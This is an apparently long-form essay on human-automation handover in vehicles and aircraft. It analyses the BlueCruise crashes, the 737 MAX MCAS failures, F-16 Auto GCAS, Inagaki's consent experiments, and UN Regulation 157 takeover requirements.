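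In Philadelphia, a lower speed would have helped both the driver and the automation. At 45 mph, the Hyundai would have been in clear view for nearly 8 seconds instead of 5, the 65 mph rule would not have applied, and emergency braking would have been more likely to work. Ford offers cruise control that follows speed limits, but BlueCruise does not require it, and the driver had apparently left it off. Even with it on, drivers can set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit.

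### Drivers who watch the road and still crash

Better cameras could correct the mistakes in both crashes, but a driver who is looking at the road may still not be ready to take over. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues report three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. They supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes while following another vehicle, which then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in their path.

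The researchers gave some drivers reminders to supervise, which kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Explaining the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities beforehand did not prevent these crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it.

In that situation, drivers whom any gaze tracker would have rated as attentive had at best about a 72% chance of taking over successfully, close to the figure assumed for a distracted driver in the decision rule example. Those who failed did not understand that they had to act. A trust estimate could therefore complement a measure of attention, because a driver who watches the road but trusts the car completely may wait too long. No one has shown that an estimator can identify such drivers in time.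 People may also behave differently on a public road than on a test track. They may be quicker to protect themselves, or less alert because nobody is observing them.

Steering torque, the force a driver applies to turn the wheel, is an older and weaker sign of attention. Many carmakers once relied on it alone because it shows that a hand is on the wheel. In its hands-on mode, BlueCruise monitors both torque and gaze, and shows a warning after 15 seconds without torque. Torque doesn't show where the driver is looking, and drivers can fake it by hanging a weight on the wheel. It is also a poor test of whether people follow instructions. In a Tesla that crashed in Florida in 2016, the system had detected torque for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was in use. The Philadelphia driver's forearms were resting on the wheel, so a torque sensor might not have triggered a warning either. NTSB regards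 Ford's camera as an improvement on torque alone, despite its faults.

Another approach is to give drivers more to do so that their attention is less likely to wander. The NTSB cites research on systems that let the driver and the car steer together. These systems hold the lane less precisely, but drivers stay more engaged, partly because they can feel the imperfections. This supports Abbink's case for blended control, but blended control works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and BlueCruise's selling point is hands-free driving.

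### Recommendations and changes since the crashes

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It asked Ford to revise the monitoring system so that it warns about accumulated short glances away from the road, can tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and times its alerts to minimize how long the driver looks away. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, since drivers can turn it off, and to reduce how far cars may exceed the speed limit. These requests apply to new vehicles and would not change cars already on the road.

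The board asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on such systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what the systems can do.

NTSB also recommends that new cars automatically notify their makers of serious crashes and record what the automation and the monitoring system were doing. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when investigators got in touch. A carmaker that does not hear about such crashes cannot tell how often its monitoring system rates distracted drivers as attentive.

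Ford reported both crashes to NHTSA, decoded the cars' data for the investigators and helped them with the phone test. Besides the braking standard, NHTSA issued a rule in December 2024 that extends crash recording in new cars from 5 seconds to 20 but does not cover data on automation. The agency had planned to consider adding such data but dropped the plan in 2025. It also missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for requiring technology that detects drunk drivers.

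NHTSA has made more progress on distraction. In 2025 it told NTSB that it could develop a performance standard for driver monitoring without SAE International, which had shown little interest in helping. It presented the first results of its research that November. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether the driver or the car is steering.

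## Two aircraft systems that take control from the pilot

While BlueCruise updates its estimate of the driver's attention throughout a journey, Boeing made one estimate, when designing the 737 MAX, of how pilots would react to a certain fault, and applied it to every crew on every flight. That estimate was too optimistic. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Like the 737 MAX, the F-16 fighter has a system that takes control without the pilot's approval, but the F-16's system has saved at least a dozen aircraft. Its rule works whether the pilot is alert, confused or unconscious.

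### How MCAS moved the tail

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and they tend to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that MCAS made the aircraft handle so much like older 737s that pilots needed no simulator training to switch.

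MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle-of-attack reading exceeded a threshold, the software moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5°. They could stop or reverse this movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which pilots use to adjust the stabiliser until the aircraft holds its path without force on the control column. If the reading was still above the threshold 5 seconds after the pilots released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

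Two design choices made a false reading dangerous. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but Boeing had to disable that function while MCAS was operating, so a pilot's most natural reaction no longer stopped the stabiliser.

According to KNKT's figures, MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81° in 3 seconds, so a full 2.5° activation took about 9 seconds. The stabiliser can tilt at most 4.2° nose-down, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the limit.

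### The pilot that Boeing assumed

Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report, lists four of its assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the fault and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately trim away any extra force on the column.
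- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

The NTSB does not say how many seconds "immediately" means. According to KNKT, Boeing followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that crews would respond within 3 seconds.

These assumptions amount to an estimate of the machine's trust in the human, fixed at the design stage. In terms of the decision rule, Boeing set rH close to 1 for every crew, regardless of what else was going wrong in the cockpit, and no sensor or software could revise that value in flight.

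The estimate also determined how reliable the system had to be. Because Boeing expected pilots to correct the fault, it classed a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "hazardous", the next class up. A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one only once in 10 million. The lower class also meant that Boeing didn't have to do two detailed analyses that could have revealed the system's dependence on a single sensor.

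If a fault occurs as often as the major class allows and one crew in ten fails to correct it, the result is one crash per million flight hours. That is ten times the rate allowed for hazardous failures, which are less severe than a crash. To bring crashes down to even that rate, 99 crews in 100 would have to correct the fault.

The sensor was not especially unreliable. Boeing told KNKT that 737s had 25 stall warnings, mostly due to faulty angle-of-attack readings, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one per 9.6 million hours, close to the limit for a hazardous failure. KNKT estimates a much higher failure rate for the 737 MAX, but that estimate is based on a single failure. Misjudging the pilots may therefore have mattered more than misjudging the sensor.

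### What the simulator left out

Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator. It made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, and the pilots coped by pulling on the column. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause such a movement, so the pilots faced none of the alarms that reading would also set off.

The original design limited MCAS to 0.6°. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° at low speed and kept the "major" classification. KNKT's report is inconsistent on whether pilots experienced the full 2.5° in the simulator. One passage describes a low-speed test that Boeing rated as minor, but another states that no such test took place.

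Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations. They judged these no worse than a single one because they assumed the crew would correct each movement with trim before the next. That assumption gave them no reason to test what would happen if the crew did not.

### What three crews did

False sensor readings activated MCAS on three flights. The first two were consecutive flights of the same Lion Air aircraft, whose left sensor read about 20° too high. On the third, the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the left sensor read 59° higher than the right.

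| Flight | Early response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | Pulled back on the column within 2–3 seconds | The crew identified the problem after 3 minutes 40 seconds, switched off the electric trim and landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Pulled back in under 2 seconds, but used the trim switches only after MCAS had run for 10 seconds | The crew countered more than 20 activations, the last few only partly, and 189 people died |
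| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Partly trimmed back about 3 seconds after the first movement ended | The crew switched off the electric trim with the aircraft still out of trim, then apparently switched it on again, and 157 people died |

Both Lion Air crews pulled the control column as quickly as Boeing had assumed they would. KNKT points out that they were reacting to the growing force on the column, not to MCAS, which they did not know about. They took longer to trim the force away, and they either took minutes to understand its cause or never understood it. Boeing's estimate had treated all three steps as one quick response.

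The alarms made the cause harder to find. The false reading activated the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and on the flight that landed it ran for about 96 minutes. Messages also warned that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. These signs pointed to other checklists, and KNKT suggests that the shaker's noise may have masked the sound of the trim wheel turning. The fault also did not resemble the runaway stabiliser that pilots had trained for, which moves continuously, because MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and then started again.

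The crew that survived had an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat, who warned them that the aircraft was diving. The captain later switched the electric trim back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched the trim off for the rest of the flight. On the next day's flight, the captain kept control by trimming repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little. The force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, although the certification rules allow no more than 75, even briefly.

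The Ethiopian crew had an advantage over both Lion Air crews, because by then Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to respond. The crew discussed the right switches and used them, but they still had to pull hard to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the switches were on again. MCAS activated 5 seconds after those inputs.

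Investigators disagree about how much blame this crew deserves. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), names the repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's summary in *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB replied that good crew management under the existing procedures would have saved the aircraft, as reported in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The NTSB also attributes the false reading to an impact, most likely a bird strike, that tore off the sensor's vane.

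Even if the NTSB is right about the crew, that does not justify Boeing's estimate, because a designer needs to know how often real crews will succeed, not whether a crew that did everything well could have. Regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but had not required training in how to use them, and written instructions were not enough here.

### The redesign

In a statement on the Lion Air investigation, Boeing announced three changes to MCAS:

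- **Two sensors:** MCAS activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
- **One activation:** it acts only once in response to a false reading.
- **Limited authority:** pilots can always overcome its effect with the control column.

The first change makes mistaken activations rarer. If the sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which is right, so it stays inactive and the pilots fly without it. Both sensors could still give the same wrong value, for example after the same maintenance error on both sides. The other two changes limit the harm in that case.

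The limit on authority matters most for the trust estimate. Under the old design, pilots had to trim correctly or identify the fault before the force on the column became too great for them. Now pulling on the column is enough, and both Lion Air crews did that within about 3 seconds. The new design still relies on pilots, but for an action that crews have taken under stress.

The NTSB recommended changes that would apply beyond this one aircraft. It asked the FAA to require that manufacturers, whenever they assume pilots will respond to a fault immediately and correctly, consider every alarm the fault could set off. It also asked for proven methods of checking such assumptions, and for cockpit displays that show pilots which action to take first when several alarms sound at once.

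### A system that waits until the last moment

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, describes how it predicts a collision by combining the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can override the system or add to the pull during the manoeuvre.

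The timing is the important part of the rule. A simplified calculation shows why. If an aircraft flies at a constant speed v with its wings level and pulls out of a dive at angle γ with a load of n times gravity, the height it loses is

(v² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres per second in a 45° dive, the aircraft descends 177 metres every second. The table compares the latest moments at which pilots planning different pull-outs could start.

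| Pull-out | Height lost | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 4g | 593 m | 0.8 seconds before the system must act |
| 5g (the system) | 450 m | – |
| 7g | 304 m | 0.8 seconds after the system must act |

By the time the system acts, it is too late for the pilot to pull out at 4g. The system does not need to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or too focused on a target.

The decision rule explains why the machine waits until the last moment to act. For a transfer from person to machine, rH is the chance that the pilot will still avoid the ground if the machine does nothing. Five seconds before the last moment, that chance is nearly 1 for an alert pilot diving on purpose and nearly 0 for an unconscious one, so a machine that decided then would have to tell the two apart. At the last moment, the chance is low for almost any pilot who has not yet pulled up, while the machine's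 chance is still high. The machine can therefore act because the aircraft is still heading for the ground, without estimating the pilot's state.

It also leaves no time to ask the pilot for consent. A system that gave the pilot 2 seconds to answer would have to start 354 metres higher. At that height, a pilot planning a 4g pull-out would still have more than a second to spare, so the system would often interrupt pilots who had the dive under control.

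The rule does contain a fixed assumption that hardly any pilot means to recover later than the system would. The 7g pilot in the table is an exception and gets an unnecessary pull-up. But this error is much less dangerous than Boeing's, because a mistaken Auto GCAS activation usually takes the aircraft away from the ground and the pilot can cancel it, whereas a mistaken MCAS activation pushed an airliner towards the ground and the crew had to rescue it.

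Needless activations would still be a serious fault. They could spoil an attack or endanger nearby aircraft, and they would give pilots a reason to distrust the system. The plant operators in Muir and Moray's experiments returned to manual control when they distrusted the automation, and a pilot who has learned to expect false alarms might override a necessary pull-up. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, therefore requires that the system activate only when it must to prevent a collision.

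### Saves and limits

Published counts of saves vary, probably because they date from different years. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. The pilot of one of those F-22s became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

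Several of the rescued pilots had passed out in hard turns, which drain blood from the brain. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* describes two such cases over a Nevada range, where the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Neither pilot could have responded to a request for consent in time, but both regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to complete it.

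These counts of saves are an incomplete safety record because they leave out needless activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, and that such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. If both figures are right, the system cannot prevent about a quarter of F-16 pilot deaths.

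As AFRL notes, the system also relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, so a wrong position or an error in the map can cause it to respond incorrectly. It does not prevent collisions between aircraft, for which Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed a separate system. It can only command a recovery that the aircraft is able to fly.

Air forces evidently consider these limits acceptable. The US Air Force is expanding and upgrading the system on its F-16s, according to Teichmann's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit it to two of its carrier jets. In December 2026, Israel's defence ministry signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to put such a system on its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

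### When may a machine act without consent?

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, argues that a machine should sometimes act without permission because in an emergency there is no time to ask. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005) tested the idea in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, using a simulated car that follows another at 100 km/h. The car in front suddenly brakes harder than the follower's cruise control can match.

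The researchers compared three designs using a standard ten-level scale of automation. At level 4, the car only warns the driver. At level 6, it also brakes by itself if the driver doesn't respond within 2 seconds. At level 6.5, which the researchers had added to the scale, the car brakes immediately and tells the driver at the same time. The announcement is meant to prevent what engineers call an automation surprise, in which a machine does something its user neither expects nor understands.

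The simulated drivers became less vigilant after long runs of smooth automatic driving, and some ended up not reacting at all. In one typical setting, 5,000 runs of each design gave these numbers of crashes:

| Design | 80 m between the cars | 50 m between the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Warn only (level 4) | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| Warn, wait 2 seconds, then brake (level 6) | 0 | 1,280 |
| Warn and brake at once (level 6.5) | 0 | 0 |

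The car had time to wait for the driver at 80 metres, but at 50 metres waiting cancelled most of the benefit of automatic braking. Inagaki and colleagues conclude that the right level of automation depends on the time available, and that a high level suits emergencies but not ordinary driving.

Waiting for consent caused collisions in this setting, but the level 6 design still provided most of its protection, which a count of crashes doesn't show. At the simulated braking rates, a car whose driver never reacts needs about 51 metres to stop under this design, just over a metre more than it has, so it would hit the car in front at roughly 11 km/h. With only a warning, the same driver would hit it at about 50 km/h.

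Inagaki's experience shows that a high level of automation can be dangerous when there is no emergency. On a motorway near Tokyo, a lane-keeping system inferred from Inagaki's steering that the driver was not taking an active part, and handed the steering back. It announced this by voice but did not check that the driver had understood. Inagaki missed the message, and the car went straight on at a gentle curve and crossed the lane boundary.

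The main practical objection to acting without consent is that people who know the machine will save them may stop watching. Inagaki and colleagues take the objection seriously. In another experiment, 20 students learned to rely on a braking alert, and when it failed to sound they took 2.63 seconds to brake, compared with 1.62 seconds before they had any alert. The simulation shows how much lost vigilance could matter. With a 50-metre gap, the design that braked after 2 seconds led to 1,280 crashes. The warning-only design led to 19 when its drivers lost vigilance half as fast.

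Inagaki and colleagues answer that immediate braking led to no crashes even with the less vigilant drivers. But the automatic brakes in their simulation always worked. If the brakes failed in more than about 1.3% of emergencies and left these drivers with only the warning, there would be more than 19 crashes, and vigilant drivers without automatic braking would be safer. The case for acting without consent therefore depends on how reliable the machine is and how much it changes the people who use it.

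Many people also object that the pilot or driver should have the last word, because that person answers for the outcome and may have information the machine lacks. MCAS strongly supports this view. It acted repeatedly and without any announcement on false data about the aircraft, and most pilots had never heard of it before the first crash. But if automation always needed the pilot's consent to take control, the unconscious F-16 pilots would have died.

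Auto GCAS avoids much of this conflict by acting first and letting the pilot override it afterwards. However, a disoriented pilot who feels certain that the aircraft is flying level can use the override to cancel a correct recovery.

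## UN Regulation 157 and the car that must find out whether its driver is available

Unlike Auto GCAS, which acts without assessing the pilot's state, a car with conditional automation must monitor its driver. The car may drive for an hour while the driver watches a film, but the driver has to take over when it reaches roadworks or its motorway exit. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) therefore requires the car to keep checking that the driver is able to respond, to request a takeover in good time, and to stop by itself if the driver does not take over.

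The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which control steering and speed without further input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The rules came into force in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties. The original version capped speed at 60 km/h, and amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Going by the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), none of the four supplements since then changes how the car assesses its driver or requests a takeover.

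Few carmakers have sold such systems. In 2025, German buyers could order two: Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which works at up to 95 km/h, and BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which works at up to 60 km/h.

### Two signs within 30 seconds

The car must detect whether the driver is in the seat, is wearing the seat belt and is available to take over. Availability is the hardest to detect. The regulation treats the driver as unavailable unless the car has confirmed availability through at least two separate checks in the last 30 seconds. These checks can use, for example, blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movements, or use of a control that only the driver can reach. Carmakers choose the checks and must justify their choice with evidence.

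This estimate is the machine's trust in the human, and the standard is low. Someone absorbed in a film counts as available because they blink and shift in the seat. BlueCruise is stricter because it relies on its driver to notice hazards. A car under Regulation 157 must handle hazards itself, including stopping behind a stationary vehicle at any of its operating speeds, so it only needs a driver who can respond when asked to take over.

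If the car no longer has two signs, it must warn the driver at once. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. A car that used all the time the regulation allows would respond like this to a driver who passed out at 130 km/h:

| Time since the last two signs | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 s | The car rates the driver as unavailable and gives a warning |
| 45 s | It requests a takeover |
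| 49 s | It escalates the request |
| 55 s | It may begin to stop |
| 64 s | It is stationary, about 2.1 km further on |

A minute is a long time for a car to carry an unconscious driver, but the car is meant to drive competently throughout, so the delay matters most if the automation fails before the minute ends.

Requiring two signs protects against an error in either one, but the protection is weaker if the car can accept any two from a longer list or if the errors are related. Suppose each sign wrongly indicates that 10% of sleeping drivers are available. If the errors are independent, a car that checks two signs and requires both will accept 1% of sleeping drivers. A car that checks four signs and accepts any two will accept about 5%, so adding sensors can make the test less strict. The errors may also not be independent. If one camera measures both blinking and head movement, for example,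 a pair of sunglasses might disrupt both measurements.

### The takeover request

The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. Changes on either side can trigger one:

| What changes | When the car must request a takeover |
|---|---|
| A planned event is coming, such as a motorway exit | Early enough to stop before it if nobody responds |
| An unplanned event occurs, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | On detecting it |
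| The automation develops a fault that stops it meeting the rules | Immediately |
| The driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt | On detecting it |
| The driver shows fewer than two signs of availability | After at most 15 seconds of warning |

In the last row, the car asks a driver who may be asleep to take over. The request is a further test of the driver and does not itself hand over control. The car keeps driving until the driver responds or it begins to stop. A driver who was only sitting very still can pass the test by taking the wheel and looking up. The request is therefore consistent with the decision rule, in which a low chance of success for the human (rH) is a reason to leave the machine in control.

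The request must start with a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration. Any film or game on the car's own screens must stop at once. Within 4 seconds the car must escalate the warning and, if it is moving, add a warning the driver can feel, such as a jolt of the brakes. The car may slow down during this time but may not normally stop.

Under Regulation 157, if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request began before starting its fallback, called a minimum risk manoeuvre. It may start the manoeuvre immediately only after a severe failure of the car or the automation. During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

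For a planned event, these figures determine how early the request must come:

| Speed | Distance covered in 10 s | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Latest point for the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m before the event |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m before the event |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m before the event |

An obstacle such as a load falling off a lorry may appear less than half a kilometre ahead, so the car can't count on the driver to avoid it. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary or swerve, whatever stage the takeover request has reached.

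### When the driver's hands and feet switch the system off

A driver can also take control without being asked. The car has a dedicated off switch, and its design must ensure that the driver has hold of the steering when using it. Other inputs have different effects depending on where the driver's hands are:

| Driver's input | Effect |
|---|---|
| Steers firmly enough while holding the wheel | Switches the system off |
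| Overrides its speed with a pedal while holding the wheel | Switches the system off |
| Brakes harder than the system without holding the wheel | The car slows as the driver wants and requests a takeover |
| Presses the accelerator without holding the wheel | The car may speed up within the rules and requests a takeover |
| Takes hold of the wheel after a takeover request | Switches the system off if the car confirms that the driver is attentive |

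Without the condition about hands, a driver who stamped on the brake while holding a newspaper would also switch off the steering, leaving nobody in control of it. Once the system is off, the car must not switch to a lesser mode that keeps steering or holding the speed, because the driver might not realise how much of the driving they now had to do. Emergency braking stays on, and the car may fade out corrective steering while the driver gets used to the wheel.

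In the last row, the regulation requires more of the driver than availability. The car must confirm that the driver is looking mainly at the road, or at the mirrors, or that their head movements are mainly directed towards driving. The car therefore makes two estimates of the driver, a loose one while it drives and a stricter one before it gives up control. The stricter one depends on gaze and head position, and the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia showed that a phone held in front of the windscreen can defeat such a measure.

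The regulation also requires the steering force and duration needed to switch off the system to vary with, among other things, the criteria for driver attentiveness. A carmaker can thus require a longer or stronger pull from a driver who is looking at a phone and may have knocked the wheel by accident.

The car may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input on any control only if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. The regulation counts a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² could no longer prevent it. For a stationary obstacle, that means closer than about 28 metres at 60 km/h, or 130 metres at 130 km/h. If a driver wakes suddenly and steers sharply towards a stopped lorry in the next lane, the car may therefore limit or block the steering input.

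This exception is hard to reconcile with the regulation's introduction, which states that the driver can override the system at any time. The exception also assumes that the car perceives the road better than the driver does. Suppose the driver swerves around debris that the sensors have missed, and the car wrongly detects a vehicle in the next lane. The car may then hold its course into the debris, much as the blended controller in the earlier example drove into the hole. An F-16 pilot, by contrast, can cancel the automatic pull-up. Regulation 157 permits but does not require carmakers to suppress the driver's input, so two approved cars may behave differently.

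### Is 10 seconds enough?

Most drivers in experiments take over well within 10 seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds, although the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took over sooner in urgent situations and later if they had been using a handheld device. The regulation requires the car to switch off its own screens, but the car can't stop the driver from using a phone or reading a book.

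Averages from urgent tests may also make 10 seconds look more generous than it is, because people rush when there is an obstacle ahead. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, removed the urgency. They had 26 people in a simulator resume control when prompted, with no hazard to avoid:

| What the driver was doing | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
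| Monitoring the car | 2.0 s | 4.6 s | 26 s |
| Reading a newspaper | 3.2 s | 6.1 s | 21 s |

The median times are well under 10 seconds, but the slowest are longer than that. Oddly, the slowest time came from someone who was supposed to be watching the car. Some of these people may have taken their time, and an escalating alarm would probably have hurried them.

For a designer, the spread of response times matters more than the average. Suppose the median is 6 seconds and the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If two-thirds of drivers take between 3.6 and 9.9 seconds, about 15% will need more than 10. That share falls to about 2% if two-thirds take between 4.7 and 7.7 seconds. A carmaker whose drivers had the wider spread would therefore have roughly seven times as many cars starting to stop on the motorway.

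A slow driver can still take over while the car is stopping. If a driver needs 12 seconds to take over at 130 km/h, the car will have braked for 2 seconds and slowed to about 100 km/h by then. From the original regulation's speed cap, it will have slowed to about 31 km/h. From either starting speed, the car would have stopped before the slowest newspaper reader took over.

Drivers can also take hold of the wheel before they are ready to drive well. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that people in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off, whether it did so at a fixed interval or because they had been looking away. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than 1.2 km in 35 seconds.

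I think this is the weakest point in the sequence.

The regulation lets the car release control once the driver is holding the wheel and looking ahead. A driver can do both within seconds, long before their steering has settled, and no later step checks how well they are driving. Optional corrective steering can ease the transition, and emergency braking can still prevent some of the worst outcomes.

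### What a stop is worth

The fallback limits the damage when the car has overestimated its driver. How much it helps depends on where the car stops and on who responds to the request. Take the invented chances of success from the decision rule again: 90% for the car, 97% for an attentive driver and 70% for a distracted one. Suppose also that half of all drivers are distracted, and that a stop ends safely 98% of the time on the hard shoulder and 85% of the time in a live lane. The risks are then:

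| Policy | Stop on the hard shoulder | Stop in a live lane |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives on | 10% | 10% |
| The car hands over to every driver | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| The car requests a takeover, only attentive drivers respond, and it stops for the rest | 2.5% | 9% |
| The same, but half of the distracted drivers also take the wheel before they are ready | 9.5% | 12.8% |

The fallback removes most of the risk if it stops the car on the hard shoulder and distracted drivers leave the wheel alone. If half of them grab the wheel too soon, nearly all of that benefit disappears. Stopping in a live lane has little benefit even if none of them do.

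The regulation requires the car to stop in the place that reduces the risk most under the circumstances. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the fallback, for example to reach the hard shoulder. Systems limited to 60 km/h may stop in their own lane. Stopping in lane is more dangerous at higher speeds because drivers behind need more distance to stop. A driver who reacts in 2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 57 metres to stop from 60 km/h but 181 metres from 130 km/h. Even a system that can change lanes has to stop in its own lane if there is no hard shoulder or no gap in the traffic.

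After the stop, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car can't move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until they restart the car. This prevents a barely conscious driver from setting off again under automation, but it leaves the car standing in the lane if that driver can't move it.

### Two Teslas stopped in live lanes

Two fatal crashes in the United States show how dangerous such a position is, although neither is known to have involved a fallback. On the evening of 6 October 2025, a lorry hit a 2020 Tesla Model 3 from behind as it stood in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. WKMG ClickOrlando's *Fatal crash shuts down I-4 in Seminole County* (2025) reported that the lorry driver had tried to avoid the car. The impact pushed the Tesla into a second lorry, and the Tesla's 43-year-old driver died. At that road's 65 mph limit,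 a lorry whose driver reacts in 2 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 164 metres to stop.

The second crash happened just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. According to *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026), a pickup truck struck the whole rear of another stationary 2020 Model 3 in clear weather. The Tesla driver also died.

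The link to driver assistance became public only in late August 2026, when the news site Electrek matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. Carmakers must report certain crashes in which a level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla's entries give the system's status as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. But Tesla redacted the account of what happened, the software version, and whether the system was meant to operate on that road (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). The company classed all three as confidential business information.

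The reasons for the stops are therefore unknown. The Florida Highway Patrol could not explain the one in the Florida crash, but Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* suggests two possibilities. The car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a longstanding fault in Teslas, or the driver may have fallen ill while the system held the car in place. These would call for different remedies, because the first would be an error in the car's perception of the road, while in the second the car may have been right to stop but did so in the wrong place.

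BlueCruise's cruise control was designed to ignore cars stopped in a live lane when the BlueCruise car is travelling above 65 mph. If another car's fallback is to stop in its lane, the approaching BlueCruise driver must therefore avoid it, but may be looking at a phone.

### Supervised systems and Regulation 171

Regulation 157 did not apply to either Tesla. Both had supervised systems, which the UN covers in Regulation 171 on driver control assistance systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these systems support drivers but never replace them, and the driver remains responsible for control throughout.

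Under Regulation 157, the car must keep driving and handle whatever happens until the driver takes over, whereas under Regulation 171 the driver is supposed to be in charge already. A driver of a supervised system who isn't watching has therefore failed at the task before any warning sounds. For the same reason, a 10-second allowance would make no sense as a general rule for these systems. If a lorry has stopped 150 metres ahead, a driver at 130 km/h has about 4 seconds before reaching it.

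The distinction between supervised and conditional systems is clearer in law than it is to drivers. A supervised system may steer through a whole journey without help, and its driver may come to trust it as if it were conditional. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation 171 in April 2026, and Popa reports that the authority kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request. Outsiders therefore cannot check how it judged the system's safety.

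UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, in which the car needs no driver to fall back on. A proposed supplement, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157.

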